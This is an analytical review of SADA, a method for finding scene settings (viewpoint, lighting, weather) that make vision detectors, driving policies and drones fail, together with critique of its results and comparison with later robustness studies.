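# SADA and semantic robustness: Abdullah Hamdi and Bernard Ghanem on how vision systems fail when the scene changes

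## Attacks that change the scene instead of the pixels

SADA (Semantic Adversarial Diagnostic Attacks) finds situations in which a trained vision system fails. It changes the scene in front of the camera (the viewpoint, lighting, weather or course of a race track) rather than the pixels of the finished image. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) tested the method in simulation on an object detector, a self-driving policy and a racing drone. In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) mapped the camera angles from which well-known image classifiers recognise an object and measured the size of these reliable regions. SADA is the older work despite its later date, because a preprint had circulated since 2018.

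Both papers came from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. A November 2019 KAUST profile describes Abdullah Hamdi as a doctoral student in the Image and Video Understanding Lab of Bernard Ghanem, then an associate professor. Matthias Müller worked in the same team.

### Pixel noise and access to the network

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. These scores, called softmax values, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier picks the category with the highest score. A neural network computes the scores from the pixels using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on labelled photographs until an error measure L is low. An object detector classifies several objects in one picture and also draws a box around each.

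Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as ordinary inputs plus a small, deliberately worst-case perturbation, to which a network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The simplest recipe turns training on its head. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image x so that the error goes up, moving every pixel value by the same small amount η in whichever direction raises L:

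x* = x + η · sign(∇ₓL)

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) describe in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*. A larger η fools the classifier more often but makes the change easier for a person to spot.

The method needs the gradient ∇ₓL, which an attacker can compute only with access to the network's weights, known as white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Dreossi and colleagues describe a version where the output is just a label, while Hamdi and Ghanem describe one where it is a score, which is more useful because it shows whether a failed attempt came close. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute classifier on the target's outputs, attack the substitute using gradients, and try the result on the target.

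SADA assumes only black-box access to both the agent and the simulator. The agent is the trained system under test, which may only label images or may also drive or fly. SADA gets no gradients from the agent. It gets none from the simulator either, because the process that turns a scene description into an image is generally not differentiable.

### The case for leaving the pixels

Hamdi and colleagues change the scene instead of the pixels because the particular noise patterns that flip a label rarely arise by themselves. A car's camera, however, will sooner or later record an odd viewpoint, a low sun or an unfamiliar street layout. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on adversarial examples, had similarly suggested that images with such noise may be so improbable that test sets almost never contain them, even though one lies close to nearly every ordinary image.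 A semantic adversarial attack searches for values of semantic parameters, the numbers that describe a scene, that make the system fail.

*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence for the likelihood argument. Zeng and colleagues put a renderer (software that draws an image of a 3D scene) in front of a classifier and attacked it by changing surface shape, lighting and material. They also took noise patterns that had fooled the classifier and searched for a physical change to the scene that would produce the same image. The search did not bring the rendered image any closer to the noisy one. They concede that their rendering model was imperfect and that a better search might have succeeded, but the result is what one would expect if the noise corresponds to nothing in the physical world.

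Experiments by Zeng and colleagues also show that physical constraints make attacks much harder. Against the classifier AlexNet, pixel attacks succeeded every time, while lighting changes succeeded 30% of the time and material changes 19%, even though they altered the image about four and a half times as much. Success rose to 94% only when the attack could change all the physical properties together. Zeng and colleagues required the changes to be nearly invisible, whereas SADA lets the scene look as different as the permitted range of parameters allows.

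Protection against pixel noise does not seem to carry over to changes in colour. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, shifted the hue and saturation of a whole image by a uniform amount and kept its brightness, which left the shapes recognisable. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such images on people, lists this as the first colour-based attack that sets no limit on the size of the change. On ten classes of small photographs, the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network that other researchers had trained to withstand pixel perturbations fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. These are worst-case figures, because the attack tried up to 1,000 random shifts on each image and stopped at the first that caused an error. A single random shift of hue caused an error on a little over 14% of images, which is a better guide to what an accidental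 colour cast might do.

Changes in viewpoint reduce accuracy even more. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 objects from traffic scenes, such as school buses and fire trucks, at random positions and rotations. The classifier Inception-v3 correctly identified a median of 3.09% of the samples per object. It scored 83% on 36 ordinary views of each object, so the renderings themselves did not cause the failures. Alcorn and colleagues drew poses evenly from the whole space, including buses on their roofs and buses far from the camera. The 3.09% figure therefore measures the share of *possible* poses that the classifier handles, and is weak evidence of how it would do on the poses a car would meet. The finding that a turn of about 10 degrees could be enough to produce an error is more worrying for everyday use.

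SADA has the same gap, since it does not measure how often the failing viewpoints or weather conditions occur on real roads. The claim that they are likelier than pixel noise is therefore plausible but unmeasured. It also holds only for accidents, because someone who can tamper with the image file does not need to wait for bad light. Dreossi and colleagues, who favour semantic changes for much the same reason, say that arbitrary pixel changes still deserve study for security reasons. That problem remains unsolved, and *Position* (2025), a critique of adversarial research on language models, describes progress even on small perturbations as slow.

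### What the authors said in public

Hamdi made the argument to a wider audience in KAUST's *Testing the blind spots in artificial intelligence*, an article of 29 August 2019. "Artificial pixel perturbations are actually unlikely to occur in real-life applications," Hamdi said, while scenes outside a network's training are much more likely. Hamdi added that "no one knows exactly why" deep learning "works and when it fails", and that because people will rely on such models more and more, "we should not put blind faith" in poorly understood ones that could endanger lives. It is unclear whether Hamdi or Müller described a technology that "can fail in rare 'edge' cases", because the article attributes the quotation only to "he" after a sentence naming both.

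According to the same KAUST article, the team's method can produce "risk" maps of the scenarios in which a system fails. These are probably what the second paper calls network semantic maps, which plot a classifier's confidence against the camera angle. They map risk only in a loose sense, because they don't estimate how often an angle occurs or how much harm an error would do.

KAUST also published a longer version of the article, but neither version attributes a quotation to Ghanem by name. Ghanem's remarks on trustworthiness came later, as chair of KAUST's Center of Excellence for Generative AI, a post that KAUST's *‘Rising Stars’ in AI research explore reasoning, trust, and real-world impact* still lists in February 2026. "Trustworthiness is about more than just countering malicious behavior," Ghanem told KAUST in an undated article on misinformation; it also means making AI tools more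 reliable. That article was about generated text and images, so the remarks are weak evidence of Ghanem's views on driving systems or object detectors.

### From wrong labels to failed tasks

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), by Dreossi and colleagues, looks for classifier errors that could cause a collision, since not every wrong label is dangerous. It studies an automatic emergency brake that must keep a car at least two metres from any obstacle. The analysis first assumes a classifier that is always right, then one that is always wrong, and works out for each case the situations in which the brake still does its job. A misread image can cause a collision only where the two results differ, so the search can be limited to those situations. Within that region, the researchers moved another car along and across the road and varied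 the brightness. Some of the errors they found were harmless, such as a misread car far ahead, but one involved a nearby car slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough to threaten the two-metre rule.

SADA was therefore not the first work to test a neural network inside a system that acts over time. It makes the narrower claim of presenting the first adversarial attacks in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its method requires less preparation than the braking study, since it needs a simulator and a score, while Dreossi and colleagues needed a safety rule in formal logic and an analysis of the system around the network.

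Hamdi and colleagues also wanted SADA to find the whole distribution of settings at which an agent fails, so that a developer could see, for example, whether a detector misses trucks mainly from above. Hosseini and Poovendran, Zeng and colleagues, and Alcorn and colleagues all looked for individual failures, one altered image at a time. Hamdi and Ghanem soon criticized SADA's method, writing in their 2019 paper that its reliance on sampling does not scale as the number of scene parameters grows.

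### The general framework

The framework has an environment E, usually a simulator, whose scene depends on a list of d numbers, μ. Each number has a permitted range, from μ_min to μ_max. In the detector experiment, μ contains eight numbers, including the camera's distance and the light's direction.

Once μ is set, the agent A goes through an episode of T time steps. At step t the environment is in some state s_t and produces an observation o_t, typically an image. The agent responds with an action a_t. The environment then issues a reward r_t = R(s_t, a_t) and moves to its next state, s_(t+1) = E_μ(s_t, a_t). The rewards add up to the episode score:

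Q(A, E_μ) = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

The loop resembles reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial to collect more reward, but here the agent is already trained and stays fixed. Instead, the adversary G learns. G is a program that proposes μ before the episode and receives Q after it.

The agent has failed when Q ≤ ε, where ε is a fooling threshold that the tester picks for each task. From this Hamdi and colleagues define the fooling distribution P_μ′:

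μ′ ~ P_μ′ ⇔ Q(A, E_μ′) ≤ ε, with μ′ in [μ_min, μ_max]^d

In words, a setting belongs to the fooling distribution exactly when it lies within the permitted ranges and the agent fails there.

A pixel attack fits the same scheme. The agent is now a classifier, the environment is a set of labelled images, and μ is the noise, with one entry for every colour value of every pixel. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels gives μ 1.8 million entries, against the detector's eight. There is a single time step. The observation is x + μ, the image with the noise added. If l_y is the softmax value of the right label and l_j the highest value among the wrong ones, the score is

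Q = max(l_y − l_j, 0)

and the threshold is ε = 0. Suppose the classifier gives a clean picture of a bus 0.7 for "bus" and 0.2 for the runner-up. Then Q is 0.5 and the classifier has passed. If noise changes those values to 0.3 and 0.6, the difference is negative, Q is 0, and the condition Q ≤ ε holds. The table sets this case beside two of SADA's own.

| | Pixel attack on a classifier | Scene attack on a detector | Scene attack on a driving policy |
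|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters μ | noise added to each pixel | camera, light and other scene settings | camera position and tilt, weather |
| Observation | image plus noise | one rendered image | a stream of rendered images |
| Time steps T | 1 | 1 | until arrival or a time limit |
| Score Q | lead of the right label, never below 0 | confidence in the right label | share of five drives completed |
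| Threshold ε | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Pixel attacks fit SADA's definition a little less closely than "special case" suggests. The usual pixel attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. SADA's condition requires only that the label change, so any noise that keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1 would qualify, including noise that covers the bus completely. Hamdi and colleagues say that matching the fooling distribution keeps unrealistic attacks out. In practice, the ranges for μ have to exclude them, since nothing else in the definition separates a believable scene from an absurd one.

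The definition also specifies which settings belong to the fooling distribution, but not how probable each should be. A viewpoint that a driver sees every day qualifies on the same terms as one that never occurs. Strictly, the adversary must generate every setting that causes a failure and no others, but a finite number of trials in a black-box simulator cannot establish that it has done so. SADA trains a generator, called a black-box generative adversarial network (BBGAN), to approximate the fooling distribution from the worst-scoring settings in a random sample.

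## The object detector: training a network to produce failures

SADA's largest experiment tests YOLOv3, an object detector fast enough for live video. The network processes the whole picture and outputs boxes and labels in a single pass, which saves time but reduces accuracy somewhat.

Hamdi and colleagues built the test scenes in Blender, a free 3D program. Each scene shows an open urban space with one object in the middle, drawn from a collection of 100 shapes in 12 classes, including cars, trucks, bicycles, chairs and aeroplanes. The eight scene parameters, each rescaled to run from −1 to 1, are the camera's distance, its angle around the object and its pitch, the same two angles for a spotlight, and three values for the object's colour. The program picks the object's shape at random from the class for every picture, so the detector may recognise one truck and miss another with the same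 eight parameter values.

Q is the highest confidence that YOLOv3 assigns to the correct class among its top boxes, and a Q of 0.3 or less counts as a failure. Q does not depend on the box's position, so a correct label on the wrong part of the image would still count as a success.

### How BBGAN works

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator tries to tell these samples from real ones. The samples are usually images, but in BBGAN they are lists of eight scene parameters. Nobody has a ready-made collection of failures to use as the real samples, so the method first has to make one:

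1. Draw N = 20,000 settings evenly from the permitted ranges, render a picture of the chosen class for each, and record Q. Over 12 classes this takes 240,000 pictures.
2. Sort the settings by Q and keep the 100 lowest. These form the induced set, S.
3. Train a generator G and a discriminator D, each a small network with two layers, using S as the real samples.
4. Drop the discriminator and draw new settings from G.

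The training in step 3 uses the ordinary GAN loss:

min_G max_D  E_(μ~S)[log D(μ)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, z is a list of random numbers, and D(μ) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that μ came from the induced set S. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to increase the expression, by giving high values to members of S and low values to generated settings. It adjusts the generator's weights to decrease the expression, which is possible only if the generator produces settings that the discriminator rates as likely members of S. Q does not appear in the loss, so the scores affect training only through the choice of the 100 settings, and the generator gets no feedback on whether its own settings make the detector fail.

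Boosting supplies some of that feedback. After a round of training, new settings from the generator join the pool with their scores, and the selection and training start again from the larger pool:

Ω_k = Ω_(k−1) ∪ {βN settings from G_(k−1)}

Ω_k is the pool in round k, and β controls how many generated settings enter it. Hamdi and colleagues set β to 0.5, but to save compute they scored only 10% and entered each result five times. The 100 lowest-scoring entries in a boosted pool may therefore contain as few as 20 different settings.

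### How often the generated scenes fool YOLOv3

The attack fooling rate (AFR) is the share of a method's proposed settings at which the agent fails. Each method proposed 250 settings per class. The table also gives the average standard deviation of the proposed parameters (the parameter spread), a rough measure of their variety.

| Method | What it learns from | Average AFR, 12 classes | Parameter spread |
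|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | nothing | 45.7% | 0.584 |
| Support vector machine | all the scored settings | 45.8% | 0.576 |
| Gaussian process regression | all the scored settings | 45.3% | 0.492 |
| Single Gaussian | the induced set | 47.0% | 0.548 |
| Mixture of 10 Gaussians | the induced set | 49.0% | 0.567 |
| Bayesian optimisation | its own search of 10,000 steps | 56.1% | 0.540 |
| BBGAN | the induced set | 74.5% | 0.119 |
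| BBGAN with boosting | the induced set, renewed each round | 80.5% | 0.100 |

BBGAN clearly has the best AFR. The next-best method, Bayesian optimisation, uses the scores so far to choose each new setting, and it learned from half as many pictures as BBGAN did.

The random baseline of 45.7% is questionable, because the 20,000 settings in the original pool are also random and only 37.1% of them fool the detector. The supplement gives the baseline as 46.2%, and its random figures are roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times the pool's in every class. Such a consistent gap looks more like a difference in sampling or counting than chance, and Hamdi and colleagues do not explain it. BBGAN's lead is large enough to hold against either baseline.

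Results varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. BBGAN fooled the detector on only 13.2% of aeroplane scenes, barely above the random baseline of 11.3%, and boosting raised this to 33%. Boosting also raised the rate for motorbikes from 45.2% to 82.0%. But it lowered the rate for five of the 12 classes: cars (81.6% to 67.4%), boats (90.0% to 78.8%), benches (91.6% to 82.4%), dining tables (99.2% to 90.2%) and trains (99.2% to 98.4%). In the main text, Hamdi and colleagues describe boosting as very effective and give separate figures only for bicycles, motorbikes and trucks, all of which improved.

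The supplement also gives a proof that boosting never raises the detector's average score from one round to the next. The proof assumes that the induced set is as large as the batch of generated settings added to the pool. With N = 20,000 and β = 0.5, that would be 10,000 settings, but the experiment kept 100. The proof also assumes that a generator's output scores the same on average as its training set. It does not apply to the experiment, so the five classes that got worse do not contradict it.

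### Does it learn the whole fooling distribution?

On average, about 7,400 of the 20,000 random scenes per class meet the test's definition of failure, but BBGAN keeps only the 100 with the lowest scores. A scene in which the detector's confidence is 0.2 therefore counts as a failure in the results but will probably not be used to train the generator.

The generator then loses most of the variety that remains. Settings drawn evenly between −1 and 1 have a spread of 0.577, while BBGAN's have a spread of 0.119, or 0.100 after boosting. Most of the narrowing happens while the GAN trains, not when the 100 settings in the induced set are selected. A single Gaussian fitted to those settings has a spread of 0.548, and since such a fit copies the variance of its data, the settings must be almost as scattered as random ones. If every parameter had a spread of 0.100 and the generated settings filled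 a box evenly, that box would take up less than a millionth of the parameter space.

This probably also explains BBGAN's high AFR. A mixture of 50 Gaussians, which stays close to the 100 training settings, fools the detector only 47.8% of the time. Many of those settings may have scored low because the program happened to pick a shape that YOLOv3 detects poorly from any side, and the next picture uses another shape. BBGAN seems to settle on one small region. Its AFR is close to 100% for trains, where the detector fails on nearly every shape in that region, but close to random for aeroplanes, where the region is a poor choice.

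Hamdi and colleagues do give an argument that BBGAN converges to the whole fooling distribution. They define a function that is zero wherever the agent fails and positive elsewhere:

f(μ) = max(0, Q − ε)

Every failing setting is then a minimum of f. A theorem on exhaustive search shows that increasingly dense sampling reaches the minima of a function, so an unlimited sample should yield an induced set containing all the failures. The generator will then reproduce the distribution of its training set, according to a result from the 2014 paper that introduced GANs.

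The argument requires the induced set to grow without limit. With the size fixed at 100, drawing more random scenes would only make the selection more extreme. The GAN result also assumes that the networks have sufficient capacity and that the discriminator is optimal at every step, and neither is guaranteed with two small networks. The objective doesn't prevent the generator from repeating a single failing setting, because Hamdi and colleagues relax the strict definition for BBGAN so that the generated settings need only lie *within* the set of failures.

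That behaviour is known as mode collapse, and the paper describes four checks against it. One compares four generated settings with their nearest neighbours in the training set and finds distances of 0.56 to 0.81. This shows that the generator did not copy those examples, but a generator that produced the same new setting every time could also pass. Another check confirms that the parameter spread is not zero, which rules out only total collapse. The team also looked at pictures of the generated scenes, but these would differ even if all eight parameters were the same in every scene, because each picture shows a randomly chosen shape. The most informative check plots 250 camera and light positions on a sphere around the object. The positions show some scatter, though a plot of the 7,400 known failures beside them would have shown how much variation was missing.

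Hamdi and colleagues report that YOLOv3 tends to fail when an object is viewed from above and behind or from above and in front, and when the light produces a strong reflection. Colour matters little, although BBGAN tends to produce colours close to the background. These are real weaknesses of the detector on these shapes, but the generator is too narrow to establish that they are the main ones.

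### Transfer to other 3D models and to photographs

A failure is more useful to a developer if it also occurs with objects outside the test. To test for this, Hamdi and colleagues trained new generators on single 3D models, some simple with uniform surfaces and others detailed and fully textured. One series varied only the two camera angles and the two light angles. Another varied the camera angles and the position of a pole that hid 15% of the picture. The table gives the AFR when settings learned on one model are tried on another, along with the AFR for random settings on that second model.

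| Learned on → tried on | Viewpoint and light | Random | Viewpoint and pole | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car → detailed car | 0.0% | 26.0% | 36.0% | 32.4% |
| Detailed car → simple car | 90.4% | 70.4% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| Simple motorbike → detailed motorbike A | 0.8% | 10.4% | 90.8% | 37.2% |
| Simple motorbike → detailed motorbike B | 3.2% | 13.2% | 94.0% | 39.6% |
| Detailed motorbike A → simple motorbike | 95.2% | 53.2% | 100% | 52.0% |
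| Detailed motorbike B → simple motorbike | 64.8% | 53.2% | 100% | 52.0% |

In all three tests, viewpoints learned on a simple model fooled the detector less often than random ones when applied to a detailed model. The same generator had reached 96.4% on the simple car. Such all-or-nothing results are likely when a generator produces a narrow range of settings, since they all succeed or fail together. The paper says that most attacks transfer between similar scenarios, but concedes that those learned on simple models do not carry over to detailed ones. The main experiment used 100 simple shapes, so its 80.5% may be a poor guide to how YOLOv3 would handle the same views of more realistic objects.

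Attacks with the pole transferred better, presumably because a pole across the important part of a motorbike hides it whatever its texture. All six attacks beat random settings, though the transfer from the simple car to the detailed one gained less than four points.

The paper's only quantitative test in the physical world used a toy motorbike, a mobile phone and an office spotlight. YOLOv3 failed on 21% of the photographs taken from BBGAN's angles, about five times the 4.3% failure rate for random angles. Hamdi and colleagues do not report the number of photographs, so the 4.3% could be a single failure in 23. A photograph of a toy car also received the same wrong label as the matching rendered picture.

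### Later ways of finding varied failures

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of failures directly in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested a simulated car that approaches a junction with faulty readings of another car's position and speed. Their method uses no images, but like SADA, it treats the system under test as a black box. The generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sample through many small corrections. In each round it trains on the samples that came closest to a collision, much as boosting does.

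For comparison, Wang and colleagues first collected more than 1,000 failures in each of four traffic situations by random simulation, which took three weeks on a computer cluster. The rarest kind of collision required 707 million runs. They then measured coverage, which is how fully a method's generated failures capture the range of the known ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the other car came from the north, the diffusion model caused a collision in 0.48% of its attempts, while an older method that fits a Gaussian did so in 1.30%. But the diffusion model's coverage was 0.90, compared with 0.48 for the older method. A method can therefore have a higher fooling rate because it concentrates on a few kinds of failure, and SADA's AFR does not measure this. Hamdi and colleagues could have made the same comparison without rendering any more random scenes, since they already had thousands of known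 failures for most classes.

Another approach is to reward variety during the search. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), Sorokin and Friedl describe ISU-Test, which renders car interiors with different drivers, luggage, child seats and lighting. A genetic algorithm changes and recombines scenes, favouring those that the system under test describes wrongly and those that differ from earlier scenes. The systems tested included GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two BMW prototypes. When answering fixed questions, Gemini made at least one mistake in 60.0% of ISU-Test scenes and 38.2% of random ones. For more serious errors, the rates were 15.2% and 1.5%.

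The gain in variety depended on the task. Sorokin and Friedl grouped all the failures into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached. With fixed questions, random scenes already reached nearly every cluster. When Gemini wrote free descriptions, ISU-Test reached 86% of the clusters and random scenes reached 24%. The clusters include only failures that at least one method found, so the measure doesn't account for failures that both missed.

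Besides using a toy motorbike, they rebuilt 53 scenes in a real car with three volunteers and a baby doll. One of the BMW prototypes gave the same results on the rendered and real versions for 89% of the features compared. That figure includes every feature the prototype got right both times, so it is weaker evidence that the *failures* carry over to real scenes.

Image generators can now replace the 3D scene. *SeFaR*, by Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), starts from real pictures that a system handles correctly and has a diffusion model change one feature at a time. One requirement is that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. Changing that vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal, or turning it into a truck, consistently led to violations. Teal was not on the testers' original list, but a model that answers questions about images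 identified it in the failing pictures. This method gives the developer a cause described in words instead of a set of parameter settings. It relies on the edit changing nothing else, but Sorokin and Friedl found in early trials that image generators moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera.

Failures may also be much rarer in generated pictures than in SADA's scenes. In *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), a search for rare errors in the vision systems of self-driving cars, the detector failed on 6.58% of the generated images. Five failures in 76 images would give that rate, so it is a rough figure.

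Generated objects may be hard to detect for reasons unrelated to the road. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names. Its average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, was 54% on real objects lying on roads and 19% on generated ones. Another summary measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, hardly changed, so how much harder the generated objects are depends on the measure.

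Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, used such pictures to decide what training data to collect. They generated 5,453 aerial images with controlled types of scene, season and weather, and tested three detectors, each trained on three sets of real images. Urban scenes were a weak point in all nine combinations of detector and training set, and industrial scenes in seven. Adding a few thousand real images of the weak scenes to the training data raised average precision by up to 13 points, while adding the same number of unrelated images often lowered it for two of the three detectors. The 13-point gain was measured on the generated test images, and a gain on real ones would be stronger evidence. Hamdi and colleagues had diagnosed YOLOv3's failures but did not retrain it.

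Rendered scenes still allow the tightest control. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 construction scenes and tested YOLO11s, a 2024 detector from the same family as YOLOv3, after training it further on a small set of construction photographs. When the simulated workers changed from standing to poses found on real sites, such as kneeling or bending, the share the detector found fell by about 17 percentage points. Crouching also makes people look smaller, so Agarwal and colleagues shrank the standing figures to the same height. In a subset of 130 people with little overlap, this reduced the loss from 29 points to 18.

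Before changing any poses, they replaced the original 3D people with new ones, still standing. That alone raised the share found by about 17 points, as large an effect as the poses had, so they kept the same 3D people in all the pose comparisons. SADA's car and motorbike tests had been similarly sensitive to the choice of 3D model.

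## The self-driving policy and the racing drone

In SADA's other two experiments the agent moves, so each mistake changes what its camera sees next. One agent drives a car in CARLA and the other flies a drone through a course of gates. Simulating a whole drive takes far longer than rendering one picture, so Hamdi and colleagues scored 1,000 random settings per task, compared with 20,000 per class for the detector. They again trained BBGAN on the 100 lowest-scoring settings.

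### A policy that copies a human driver

The driving policy uses a method that Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) introduced in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*. Matthias Müller worked on both papers. In imitation learning, a network studies recordings of a human driver and learns to steer and accelerate as the driver did. This breaks down at junctions, where the same image may come before a left turn or a right turn. Codevilla and colleagues therefore gave the network a command as well: follow the road, or turn left, turn right or go straight at the next junction. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

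Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the camera image and the car's speed, cᵢ is the command, aᵢ is the driver's action and F is the network's output. The error ℓ adds the squared difference in steering to a weighted squared difference in acceleration. Trained on two hours of human driving in one simulated town, the best version completed 88% of its routes there and 64% in a town not used for training.

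SADA changed the weather and the camera's height and pitch (how far it tilts up or down). The policy had to drive straight, take one turn, or navigate between two random points. Q is the share of five routes completed and ε is 0.6, so a policy that completes three of the five has failed. Each setting took 15 minutes, which adds up to 250 hours per task on a single machine, although the paper elsewhere mentions "multiple hours" per episode.

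Three out of five is a demanding standard for this policy. If it had an 88% chance of completing each route, it would fail the test about 11% of the time by chance, and with a 64% chance it would fail 59% of the time. Those completion rates come from Codevilla and colleagues, who used routes of at least a kilometre, so they may not apply to SADA's tasks. SADA's results tables also have no row for the default camera, which makes it hard to tell how many failures the changes of scene caused.

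### BBGAN's advantage disappears with three parameters

| Method | Straight: AFR (spread) | One curve: AFR (spread) | Navigation: AFR (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 8% (0.194) | 18% (0.623) | 48% (0.572) |
| Support vector machine | 96% (0.089) | 100% (0.311) | 100% (0.517) |
| Gaussian process regression | 100% (0.014) | 100% (0.268) | 100% (0.700) |
| BBGAN | 100% (0.048) | 98% (0.104) | 98% (0.137) |
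| BBGAN with boosting | 100% (0.014) | 100% (0.001) | 100% (0.058) |

Boosted BBGAN reached 100% on all three tasks, but so did Gaussian process regression, a standard method that fits a smooth surface to the scored settings and uses it to predict the scores of new ones. On the one-curve task, Gaussian process regression also found far more varied failures. Boosted BBGAN's settings had a spread of 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it proposed practically the same camera position and weather every time. Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that some baselines do well when there are only three parameters, but write that BBGAN consistently outperforms them.

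A developer with this few parameters has no reason to train a GAN. A thousand settings in three dimensions are about as dense as a grid with ten values on each axis, so plotting the failures by camera height and pitch, with one plot per type of weather, would show where the policy fails. The regression's spread of 0.700 in navigation exceeds the 0.577 of evenly drawn settings, which suggests that the failures lay towards opposite ends of the ranges, for example with the camera either very high or very low. Boosted BBGAN's spread of 0.058 is too small to include both ends.

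### Why the camera mattered more than the weather

Hamdi and colleagues found that weather affected the policy least, while slight changes in camera height and pitch affected it a lot. They suggest this is probably because training included several types of weather but kept the camera fixed.

The original training method largely fits this explanation. Codevilla and colleagues randomly changed the contrast, brightness and tone of the training images and added blur and noise. Without these changes, success in the new town fell from 64% to zero. They did not shift or rotate the images, because the correct steering would have changed too. However, two extra cameras, rotated 30 degrees from the central one, also supplied training images, with the steering adjusted to match. The training set therefore included views of the road from the side, but apparently not from a different height or pitch.

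*CIRL* (2018), which proposes a different way to train driving policies, provides independent evidence on the effect of weather. It reports results for the imitation-learning policy in CARLA's own benchmark. On the one-turn task, that policy succeeded 89% of the time in its training conditions, 90% in new weather and 59% in a new town. In the new town, new weather lowered the success rate further, to 48%.

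Another possible explanation is geometric. Rain changes how the road looks but not where it appears in the image, while tilting the camera moves the road up or down in the image, which changes the correct steering for a given image. Camera changes might therefore be harder to handle even if training had varied both equally. Hamdi and colleagues did not retrain the policy with different camera positions, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. They also describe the camera changes only as slight, without giving metres or degrees, so it is unclear whether the comparison with weather was fair.

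### Driving with a moved camera

Later researchers did retrain, including Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), whose driving network *VR-Drive* learns from camera positions not used on the car that recorded its training data. It uses Gaussian splatting to turn the real camera images into a 3D model of the scene made of many small, partly transparent blobs. It then renders the scene from a randomly moved camera and trains its planning on the new view.

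They tested it on routes in CARLA with the camera moved in five ways. The table shows the driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. TCP is an earlier driving network, and the baseline is VR-Drive without its new components.

| Camera | TCP | Baseline | VR-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 92.7 | 76.5 | 84.0 |
| Pitch +5° | 70.3 | 69.4 | 75.0 |
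| Pitch −10° | 4.7 | 45.7 | 91.3 |
| 1.0 m higher | 88.5 | 48.7 | 98.4 |
| 0.7 m lower | 0.0 | 41.6 | 80.7 |
| Moved 1.0 m along the car | 91.1 | 36.0 | 95.9 |

TCP's results support SADA's diagnosis. Raising the camera by a metre hardly affected TCP's driving, but lowering it by 0.7 metres left TCP unable to drive at all. VR-Drive scored better with the camera a metre too high than in its proper place, probably because the test used only a small number of routes, a 20% sample of an existing benchmark.

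Cho and colleagues call the moved cameras unseen, but the random positions used in training covered the same ranges as the test. They also trained a version on narrower ranges that excluded all the test positions, and evaluated it on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. Its planned path was on average 0.82 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.68 for the version trained on the full ranges and 0.91 for the baseline. Training on some camera positions therefore helped with others, though less than training on ranges that included the test positions.

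The nuScenes test is a weak measure of driving because the car never follows the planned path. AD-MLP, a network that uses no camera, came within 0.29 metres of the human path, closer than any of the networks that used cameras. In CARLA, where the network controls the car, AD-MLP's driving score was 13.6.

Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) tried another remedy in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*. They kept the training camera fixed and added features from a network already trained to estimate depth. On the same nuScenes test, lowering the camera by 0.7 metres raised the collision rate of the driving network World4Drive from 0.26% to 5.44%. The added features cut this to 0.46%. They hardly helped when the camera moved a metre along the car, with the collision rate still at 5.21%.

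Hashimoto and colleagues traced this remaining failure to an unexpected source, the coordinates their network calculates from the camera's position to locate each pixel in space. When they kept the images from the moved camera but entered its old position in this calculation, collisions fell to 0.29%. The network could therefore handle the new images but not the unfamiliar coordinates. SADA's policy did not take such coordinates as input, so the same failure can have different causes in different systems.

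Some researchers now match the camera to the system before testing it. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, gives each model a view that matches the camera height and lens of its training data as closely as possible. Otherwise, a model might fail a turn only because the camera was in the wrong place.

### Robot arms have the same weakness

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models that control robot arms on *LIBERO-Plus*, a set of 10,030 simulated tasks. The models take camera images and a written instruction, such as to pick up a can of soup, and output the arm's movements. Fei and colleagues varied seven factors, including the camera, the lighting and the arm's starting position. The model π0 completed 94.2% of the original tasks, 79.6% of those with changed lighting and 15.8% of those with a moved camera. For all ten models in the main comparison,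 success rates fell more under camera changes than under lighting changes, as SADA's diagnosis would predict.

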